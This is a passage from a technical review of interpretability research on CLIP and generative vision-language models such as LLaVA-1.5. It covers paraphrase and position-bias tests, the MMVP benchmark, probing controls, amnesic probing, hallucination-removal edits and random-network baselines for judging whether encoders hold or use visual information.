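The evidence on CLIP itself is mixed. Radford and colleagues' counting test suggests that the image embeddings hold some counting information that goes unused but also lack some. Training on captions that count objects improves counting, which suggests that ordinary captions seldom required CLIP to count.

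### Paraphrases and changed words

A good text encoder should give similar scores to captions that mean the same and lower scores to captions that are wrong. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures both. The method takes captions of 40,000 COCO images and makes paraphrases $c'$, for example by adding "In this image", and wrong versions $c^{\dagger}$ by replacing one object, colour or number. With $s(I,c)$ for the cosine similarity of image $I$ and caption $c$, the two measures are

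$$E_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|s(I,c)-s(I,c')\bigr|,\qquad E_{\text{sens}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(I,c)-s(I,c^{\dagger})\bigr].$$

The first should be small and the second large. The table also shows the percentage of cases in which the original caption outscored the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | $E_{\text{inv}}$ | $E_{\text{sens}}$ | Object | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
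| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 95 | 83 | 66 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 96 | 89 | 76 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 95 | 87 | 75 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47 | 47 | 49 |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 69 | 61 | 61 |

For CLIP, changing the number lowered the similarity by only 0.004 on average, half the typical change from a harmless paraphrase. This fits the other evidence on counting.

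The SigLIP results are hard to believe, because a model that couldn't distinguish "dog" from "cat" as the right word for a photograph would fail at zero-shot classification, which SigLIP does well. Lee suggests that SigLIP's loss trains it less to rank captions, but that wouldn't explain chance performance on objects. An error in preparing the text seems more likely, since SigLIP was trained on captions padded to a fixed length, and leaving out the padding can make its scores unreliable.

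Lee doesn't test a fix but proposes training on paraphrases and wrong captions together, much as READ-CLIP does. Lee's method measures only the final similarity, so it can't show whether information is missing or present but unused.

### The first sentence of a long caption

Retrieval accuracy also depends on where information appears in the caption. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (CVPR 2026), Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues put copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions. The extra text added no information and the captions usually still fit within the input limit, yet all four models they tested became worse at finding the right image. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 were affected most. Swapping the two sentences also reduced accuracy, by 8.5 points for SigLIP 2.

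Training on long captions doesn't remove this bias. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer text, lost 9.7 points when the first and fourth sentences swapped places and 17.1 without the first sentence. The swap is the better test because removing a sentence also removes information. In Long-CLIP's last layer, attention to words fell steadily after about the tenth position.

Lavoie and colleagues blame the training captions. Most are short, and long ones typically open with a summary that identifies the image on its own, so the model gains little from using the rest. Their fix, DeBias-CLIP, still trains on full captions but adds a second version of each. This version omits the opening summary, keeps a random selection of the other sentences in random order, and starts with blank padding so that the words fall at later positions.

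With a ViT-B/16 model, the right image came first for 79.7 per cent of descriptions, up from 71.4 for Long-CLIP. Training Long-CLIP for three epochs instead of one accounts for 3.8 points of that gain. Removing the summary added another 5.7 points, and the other two changes slightly lowered accuracy on this test but helped with short captions. After these changes, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. With SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as the starting model, the swap still lowered it by more than 6 points.

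These results are good evidence that the training captions never required the model to use later sentences. They don't show whether the embedding lacks the later details or contains them in a form that the comparison doesn't use. The falling attention suggests that some of these details never reach the embedding. A probe for details from the fourth sentence, before and after the swap, would test this directly.

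## CLIP's failures inside larger vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about images get their visual input from CLIP or a similar encoder, so they could inherit its failures. Whether they do depends on which of the encoder's outputs they receive and on how well the language model uses them.

### How a language model receives an image

A generative vision-language model usually has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into patch tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The connector $C$, a small network, converts each of them into a vector of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the sequence

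$$C(z_1),\dots,C(z_n),\;t_1,\dots,t_m,$$

in which $t_1,\dots,t_m$ stand for the words of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model, uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, at 336-pixel resolution, which yields 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. According to *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya et al., 2024), LLaVA's developers froze CLIP and trained the connector and the language model. The developers of InstructBLIP, a similar model, trained only the connector. Because CLIP was frozen, LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP have identical image encoders, so any difference in their performance comes from how they use the encoder's outputs.

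Developers usually give the language model CLIP's patch tokens rather than its single embedding, because the embedding has to summarise the image before anyone has asked a question about it. With all 576 tokens, the language model can select the ones relevant to the question, and their order preserves the image's layout. Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on patch tokens and another on the class token alone, then tested each on matching pairs of photographs from What'sUp with captions that differ only in a spatial relation. On one set of left-right pairs, the patch-token version matched both photographs correctly 68.9 per cent of the time and the class-token version 8.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

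Repairs designed for CLIP's single embedding may have no effect in larger vision-language models. For example, LABCLIP's matrix changes caption embeddings, which LLaVA never uses.

Not every open model has a contrastive encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) lists CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and SigLIP in PaliGemma, but Chameleon has a VQ-VAE, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. Brown and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 was still a common choice in 2026.

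### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) makes the best-known argument that larger models inherit CLIP's weaknesses. They searched two image collections for pairs of images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For each pair, they looked for a visible difference and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

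The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25 per cent. People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. In late 2023, GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models tested that beat guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 per cent.

GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues then tested ten CLIP-style models on 15 pairs of each type. The best model averaged 39.3 per cent. Larger models and more training data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object.

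LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with them inheriting CLIP's errors, but with only nine types, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93. Some types may also be harder whatever encoder a model uses.

Nor does a high similarity prove that CLIP has lost the difference between two images. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is

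$$\sqrt{2-2\times0.95}\approx0.32,$$

slightly more than the average distance that Lo measured between colour-swapped captions in CLIP. That leaves room for a probe to tell the images apart. The search also compared only CLIP's summary embeddings, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens.

The team added DINOv2 features to repair the models, either by averaging them with CLIP's or by interleaving the two sets of tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMVP and an instruction-following score, where higher is better.

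| Model | MMVP | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, average with 75 per cent DINOv2 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, interleaved tokens | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved tokens | 28.0 | 82.7 |

Interleaving helped the older LLaVA a good deal, but LLaVA-1.5 got only five more pairs right out of 150. MMVP also favours this repair, because the team selected only pairs that DINOv2 tells apart.

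Later results suggest that the encoder was not the main limit. In November 2024, Li and colleagues reported MMVP scores of 14.0 per cent for CLIP, 36.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and 50.0 for LLaMA-3-V, which connects the same frozen encoder to a newer language model. They turned the questions into captions and used a different scoring method, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The scores are also too old to show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

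### Better answers from the same encoder

The gap between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 is much wider on What'sUp. Li and colleagues scored each caption by the probability that LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model matched both photographs correctly. A and B are the benchmark's two sets of photographs.

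| Relation | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 as a matching model | Same, without a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, A | 1.9 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On or under, A | 23.3 | 52.4 | 35.9 | 1.9 |
| Left or right, B | 10.8 | 97.1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| In front or behind, B | 7.8 | 52.9 | 22.5 | 1.0 |

CLIP scores below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because it tends to prefer the same caption for both photographs in a pair. It then gets one right and one wrong, which matches chance accuracy on single photographs but counts as a failure on the pair.

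The team tried several ways to close the gap. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen did not help, even with hard negatives. Letting CLIP use patch tokens with positional information raised the first score from 1.9 to 22.3 per cent, still slightly below chance. Adding a stronger text encoder to that version lowered this score.

The last two columns are the most informative. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that matches images with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, except that its image embedding also depends on a question in the prompt. The model handled left and right almost perfectly with the question, but did as badly as CLIP without it. The difficulty in this task is therefore producing one embedding that contains the right details for every possible question, not using cosine similarity. For image search, however, each new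 question requires new embeddings of all the images.

The version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's class token failed too, so the useful information about left and right is probably in the patch tokens. These results therefore don't show that CLIP's summary embedding contained the missing information. Tong and colleagues could be right that the summary omits visible details, and Li and colleagues could also be right that the encoder still captures them.

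LLaVA-1.5's advantage over CLIP was smaller on other tests. On Winoground, which tests word order, LLaVA-1.5 matched both images in 39.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 27.8 per cent for CLIP. On NaturalBench, another paired benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 scored 52.2 per cent and CLIP scored 47.8 per cent.

### Where visual information goes unused

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares whole vision-language models with direct readouts of their image encoders to see how much visual information the models fail to use. The six tasks include judging depth and finding corresponding points in two images. To match points, a readout can compare the encoder's features at the marked locations without the language model. The whole models did much worse than the readouts, and often little better than guessing.

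The team then tested three explanations:

1. The visual information might degrade on its way through the model. But probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder itself, Fu and colleagues found.
2. The prompt might be unclear. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little.
3. The language model might underuse the information. When the team fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, fine-tuning the language model helped most, according to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*.

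The models also gave similar multiple-choice answers with and without the image, which supports the third explanation. One of the encoders was a DINO model, so the problem is not specific to CLIP.

A trained probe has seen examples of the task, which gives it an advantage over a model that gets only a question. *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, helps address this objection. Probes on five frozen encoders reached 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, while open models built on those encoders scored 35 to 55 per cent. Fine-tuning could remove the bottleneck but changed the encoders' probe scores by no more than a few points. Evidently, the encoders already held the information the models needed, and the models had to learn to use it. *Anchored, Not Graded* reached a similar conclusion for four models with different encoders when judging the slant of textured surfaces.

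Similar models can also lose information at different stages. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) probed models on Pascal VOC photographs after the encoder, after the connector and at the language model's response. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Encoder | Connector | Response, probe | Response, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

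In BLIP-2, most of the loss happened inside the language model. In InstructBLIP, a probe could still read the answer at the response stage, and the loss came when the model generated its answer. The same study attributes poor counting and poor recognition of closely related categories to the language model, but reports that image encoders lack information about how objects are arranged. LLaVA-1.5's success with left and right shows that CLIP's patch tokens contain at least some of this information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that its own probes of 14 encoders could miss such information because they averaged the features.

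Weak visual features don't always cause errors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked visual features from gathering context from each other in three models built on CLIP, and found that the language model could largely compensate. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder produced good features.

### Estimating the share of errors

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the encoder is at fault, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. At each layer of the language model, a probe ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each word fits the image tokens. The probe counts the evidence as present if the right word, such as "red", tends to outrank the other colours at the object's location. A second probe checks for the object itself.

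When the model answered wrongly, the evidence was present in 84.4 per cent of cases for LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. Because the probes make mistakes, the team also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and let $M=0$ mean that the probe does not find it. Among the errors,

$$P(M=0)\ge(1-\mu)\,P(M=0\mid\text{evidence absent}).$$

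Nobody can measure the last probability directly. The team assumes that it is at least as high as the rate $P(M_-=0)$ at which the probe finds nothing after someone has made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. This gives

$$\mu\ge 1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}.$$

If the probe finds no evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors on the original images and in 69 per cent after blurring, then the evidence was present in at least 77 per cent of errors ($1-0.156/0.69\approx0.77$). The paper's lower bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

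The probe gets the object's location from human annotations, whereas the model has to find the object itself. Some of the "unused" evidence may therefore reflect a failure to locate the right object rather than a failure to identify its colour. The estimates also cover only two models of about 7 billion parameters and three simple properties, so they may not hold for counting or spatial relations.

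### A search that a probe passes and LLaVA fails

CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which is built on it, seem to differ clearly on conjunctive search, the task of finding one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embedding succeeds, but LLaVA-1.5 did very poorly when Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*.

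Campbell and colleagues used images with 4 to 50 distracting objects, and half of the images contained the target. GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, but their accuracy fell substantially as the number grew. The models were always right when the target's colour was unique, however many objects there were. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer too quickly to check the objects one by one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the objects' representations interfere with one another.

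The evidence is less clear for LLaVA-1.5, because it did very poorly on all of the team's tasks. If it can't find the only red object among green ones, its problem isn't specific to binding. The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because Koishigarina and colleagues gave each classifier 800 training images but gave LLaVA-1.5 only instructions. The instructions were to describe every object before answering, which gives a small model many chances to make mistakes when there are 50 objects.

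The gap has at least four possible explanations, and one experiment could separate them. Researchers would use the same images for every test and train a classifier on the class token, the patch tokens, the connector's outputs and the language model's layers in turn. They would also include the easier search for a unique colour and a short yes-or-no question.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
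| LLaVA-1.5 can't follow the instructions | The short question raises accuracy, or the easier search fails too |
| The patch tokens lack the binding | Classifiers succeed on the class token but not on the patch tokens |
| The connector loses the binding | Classifiers succeed on the patch tokens but not on the connector's outputs |
| The language model doesn't use the binding | Classifiers succeed at every stage, but the answers remain wrong |

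The classifiers should not simply average the tokens, since that could hide a single red sphere. They also need a control without the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that probes without this control can overstate how much a model's representations depend on the image. If the last explanation is right, fine-tuning only the language model on the same 800 images should close most of the gap.

The second explanation is unlikely if CLIP resembles DINOv2, in which Huang and colleagues found much more binding information in the patch tokens than in the class token. The fourth has some support from Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025). *Visual symbolic mechanisms* found that generative models keep track of objects by an internal index of positions, which does not depend on what the objects are, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Such failures could explain how a language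 model can receive a red sphere's features and still attach the colour to something else.

### Removing objects that are not there

Generative models sometimes hallucinate, meaning here that they describe objects that are not in the picture. Jiang and colleagues used internal readouts to detect and remove such objects in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Let $h_l(k_i)$ be the representation of image token $i$ after layer $l$ of the language model, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that the model uses to turn its final representation into scores for words. The internal confidence in an object $o$ is

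$$c_o=\max_{l,i}\;\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,h_l(k_i)\bigr)_o,$$

the highest probability that any image token at any layer gives to the object's name. It tends to be lower for objects that are absent. If LLaVA-1.5 mentions a chair but $c_o$ is below 0.1, the method treats the chair as hallucinated.

The edit, called ProjectAway, uses a vector $t$ that the language model computes from the object's name. At one layer, it changes every image token $h$ that points partly in that direction:

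$$h'=h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t\qquad\text{if }h\cdot t>0.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the part of $h$ that lies along $t$. For LLaVA-1.5, the team used $\alpha=3.5$, which multiplies that part by $1-3.5=-2.5$ and so, in effect, pushes the model away from the object instead of just erasing it.

Jiang and colleagues used annotations to identify the hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. Editing these objects one at a time removed 86 per cent of them from the captions. The same edit removed only 7 per cent of the objects that were really in the images, so mistaking a real object for a hallucinated one usually does little damage.

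In the practical test, the method had to find the hallucinations itself. On 500 photographs from COCO, hallucinated objects fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP, or by 24 and 26 per cent. The comparison is with ordinary beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several candidate captions. OPERA, an earlier method that adds a penalty during generation, left 462 and 472, so the lead over the best rival was 4 and 11 per cent. About 42 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's captions still contained a hallucinated object, down from 52. (The paper's table appears to swap the labels of its two hallucination rates.)

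*DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) measured how strongly a model preferred the hallucinated word to the truthful one before and after edits based on text features. The edits changed the model's internal representations and slightly shifted the probabilities, but often not by enough to change which word the model chose. The paper also suggests that a direction computed from text alone may overlap with components the model needs to process the image.

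Other methods change the model's attention. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) uses the deeper layers to find the image regions that contain the evidence, then masks attention to emphasise them. The method needs no training, and it improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. By contrast, disabling the heads in the image encoder that respond to writing gained less than two points in generative models.

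Veikherman and colleagues checked their diagnosis with a similar intervention, increasing attention to the region containing the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found the evidence as when it had not, which would be expected if the probe distinguishes unused information from missing information. The test relied on annotations of the object's location, so it is more a check on the diagnosis than a practical repair.

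## What a probe result shows and what it does not

The evidence for the explanations of CLIP's failures varies widely in strength. For counting, the main evidence about CLIP's image embeddings is a single comparison between a probe and captions. For written words, researchers strengthened and weakened the suspected attention heads, found that CLIP's answers changed accordingly, and built a repair that works on photographs of a kind they had not used to choose the heads.

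### A ladder of evidence

It helps to rank the results that can support a diagnosis, from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can decode the property from the model's representations.
2. It decodes the property better than from a suitable control, such as an untrained encoder.
3. Changing the property inside the model changes the output.
4. A repair based on the diagnosis works on new data.
5. The diagnosis predicts failures that nobody has seen yet.

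The counting study by Pang and colleagues shows how to test whether information decoded by a probe affects the model's output. Their probes found a signal for each black stone on a Go board, but they note that this is only a correlation. So they hid one to five stones from the model's attention, in images where it otherwise counted perfectly. If the signals drive the count, hiding three stones should lower the answer by three. That prediction is harder to meet by luck than a prediction that the answer will change by some unspecified amount. They report that the stones' patches do drive the count.

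Studies don't always climb the ladder in order. The work on backgrounds started by removing heads, without any probe.

| Case | Decodable | Beats a control | Changes the output | Repair works on new data | Predicts new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding, rendered scenes | Yes | Yes for images, less clearly for text | Only through the repair | Yes, but not for new pairings | Not tested |
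| Colour binding, photographs | Not probed | – | Only through the repair | Small gain | Not tested |
| Written words | Yes | Yes, for similarly chosen heads | Yes, in both directions | Yes, from overlays to real notes | Not tested |
| Backgrounds | Not probed | Yes, against random heads | Yes | Yes on Waterbirds, barely on CounterAnimal | Not tested |
| Gender and occupation | Not probed | Yes, by a smaller margin | Yes | Yes, on new occupations | Not tested |
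| Red tint in skin images | Yes, by a sparse feature | No comparison with plain colour | Yes | Yes, on tinted images | One successful forecast |
| Camera and processing traces | Yes | Yes | Yes for compression, hardly for interpolation | Yes | Partly |
| Negation | Yes, or perhaps just the word "no" | No | Yes, where CLIP was right | Modest gain | Not tested |
| Counting | Partly | No | Not tested in CLIP | Retraining helps, without using the probe | Not tested |

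Written words are the best-supported case overall. The last column is nearly empty, and its clearest entry is the red tint, a single forecast about one classifier. Dreyer and colleagues used the sparse feature to predict that the classifier would miss more melanomas when images were redder, and it did. For camera traces, researchers predicted how training data would affect sensitivity and confirmed this by training new models, but they did not forecast errors on particular images.

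The evidence on colour binding doesn't include a test that removes the binding information from CLIP's embeddings, for good reason. CLIP already chooses between colour-swapped captions at close to chance, so removing that information could hardly make it worse. When the diagnosis is that a model ignores some information, the best available test is to make the model use it, as LABCLIP does.

### When the probe learns the task itself

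A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its training data. Its accuracy may then reflect the probe's capacity more than the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

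$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table gives percentages for three probes on the same layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

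*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task's random labels don't resemble language, because a word like "love" always gets the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its own method got 74 per cent of them right, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples before it can predict the labels, even if its final accuracy is high.

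Most of the CLIP probes in this field are linear, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the search for one red sphere, each classifier had 800 training images and an embedding of several hundred numbers, enough for a linear classifier to fit nearly any labelling of those images perfectly. Only accuracy on the held-out images is evidence. With 100 held-out images, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points, which still leaves it far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

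The two-object probes have a different safeguard. Their test scenes combined objects in new ways, so memorising the training combinations would not have helped.

### Shortcuts in the data

Testing a probe on held-out data won't reveal that it relies on a shortcut if that data contains the same shortcut as the training data. For example, the classifier that seemed to detect written words perfectly had learned to detect the researchers' overlays.

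A better control keeps the suspected shortcut in the labels but removes any other pattern a probe could learn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control in language models. Its probes predict which internal states, taken from different points in a chain of reasoning, would help a model answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore compares these probes with controls trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 real probes beat this control, with AUC higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

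The same idea would work for camera settings. To check whether a probe for ISO speed relies on darkness, a researcher could sort the photographs into groups of similar brightness and shuffle the ISO labels within each group. Brightness would predict the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones, so if the probe did better on the real labels, it would have to be using something other than brightness.

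### Information the model does not use

A representation can contain a property that plays no part in the model's answers. A simple operation on CLIP makes the point. Multiply every image embedding $x$ by the same random rotation $R$ and leave the captions alone. If a probe had weights $W$, new weights $WR^{\top}$ give exactly the same scores, because

$$(WR^{\top})(Rx)=Wx.$$

The property is as decodable as before, while zero-shot classification falls to roughly chance, since the images no longer match their captions.

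Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained networks also store information they don't need for their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences about 80 per cent of the time, nearly as often as with models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been learned in earlier training. With random initial vectors instead, accuracy for one model fell from 82 to 61 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

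To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of each representation that lies along the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.
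4. Measure how well the model still predicts words, and compare this with removing the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any removal. The table shows what happened afterwards, in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
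| Start of a phrase | 85 | 59 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94 | 86 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92 | 32 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76 | 11 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can easily detect the start of a phrase from BERT's vectors, but BERT does no worse when that information is removed. Removing part-of-speech information clearly hurts its performance. The last row is weak evidence because removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors destroys nearly everything in them, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

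The answer also depends on the task. The table covers sentences in which the word BERT had to predict was visible. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing information about where a phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

This objection is a serious problem for a claim that some trace harms performance, so Ramos and colleagues followed their camera probes with recognition tests. It hardly applies to colour binding, where the claim is that CLIP holds the information but doesn't use it.

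### What a failed probe leaves open

A model may be using information even when a linear probe for it does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues write that the model cannot be using the information in that case, which is too strong for a linear probe. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the property is whether they have the same sign. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four cases right, but a later layer could compute the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

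Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such a mismatch in a vision transformer (not a CLIP model) that they had trained to count up to ten simple shapes. They copied the patch activation for one shape from an image with two shapes into the same place in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, copying the patches changed nothing, even though probes on them were more than 90 per cent accurate. Probes could recover the count from the class token by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers.

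Each poorly decoded patch may have held only part of the count, since copying one patch in a test with three shapes raised the answer from one to two but never to three. Each probe also used only one patch, whereas the model could combine several.

Ranking directions in a model's activations by decoding accuracy can discard the one that most affects its behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the direction that most affected how the generative model Qwen3-VL-8B behaved on two kinds of text problem. That direction alone distinguished the two kinds 54 per cent of the time. Random directions averaged 82.5 per cent, because the two kinds of problem use such different words.

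These results weaken the claim that CLIP's image embeddings lack some of the information needed for counting. That claim rests on a linear probe trained on little data, and a more flexible probe trained on more data might do better.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed the significance threshold by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this.

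*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its simplest example applies a BERT model with random weights to film reviews. Many of the model's internal components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

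If a researcher tests each of the 384 attention heads in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 at the usual 5 per cent level, about 19 will pass even if none has any effect. Correcting for the number of tests fixes this simplest version of the problem.

The correction doesn't help when an effect is real but has nothing to do with training. For that, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. Apply the same method to $B$ networks with random weights, and let $T_b$ be the score for network $b$ and $T_{\text{obs}}$ the score for the trained one. The p-value is

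$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only one, it is 0.5, which is too high to count as evidence by this test.

The paper runs the test with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. In BERT, probes for positive reviews did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The third task was to predict the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and random layers lowered that to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

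The formula also works for random heads instead of random networks. Removing the location heads that Gandelsman and colleagues chose beat the best of five random removals, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. The heads that Liu and colleagues chose beat all 20 random sets, so the p-value is 0.048 for each model. Five draws were too few for a proper test, but the background result is still fairly convincing for ViT-L/14, where the margin was large.

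A random network is the right control for claims about what CLIP learned, but not for claims about what its embeddings contain. The high probe scores of untrained encoders weaken the claim that CLIP learned to bind colours to objects. But random layers can pass information through, so a probe that scores no higher on CLIP than on a random network may still be detecting information that is in the embedding. If there is enough of it for a repair, it doesn't matter whether training put it there.

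Several incompatible explanations may also fit all the evidence equally well, a problem that more data and better statistics can't solve. The paper recommends reporting all of these explanations and choosing interventions that would distinguish between them.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, and the team measured how well these descriptions identified the words on which the features were active.

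The trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, scored about the same. In the smallest models, the trained version did better. As a further control, the team replaced each word's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the descriptions reflected something about the text, but not necessarily anything the network had learned.

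The features did differ in a way that average description scores don't show. In random networks, they tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things.

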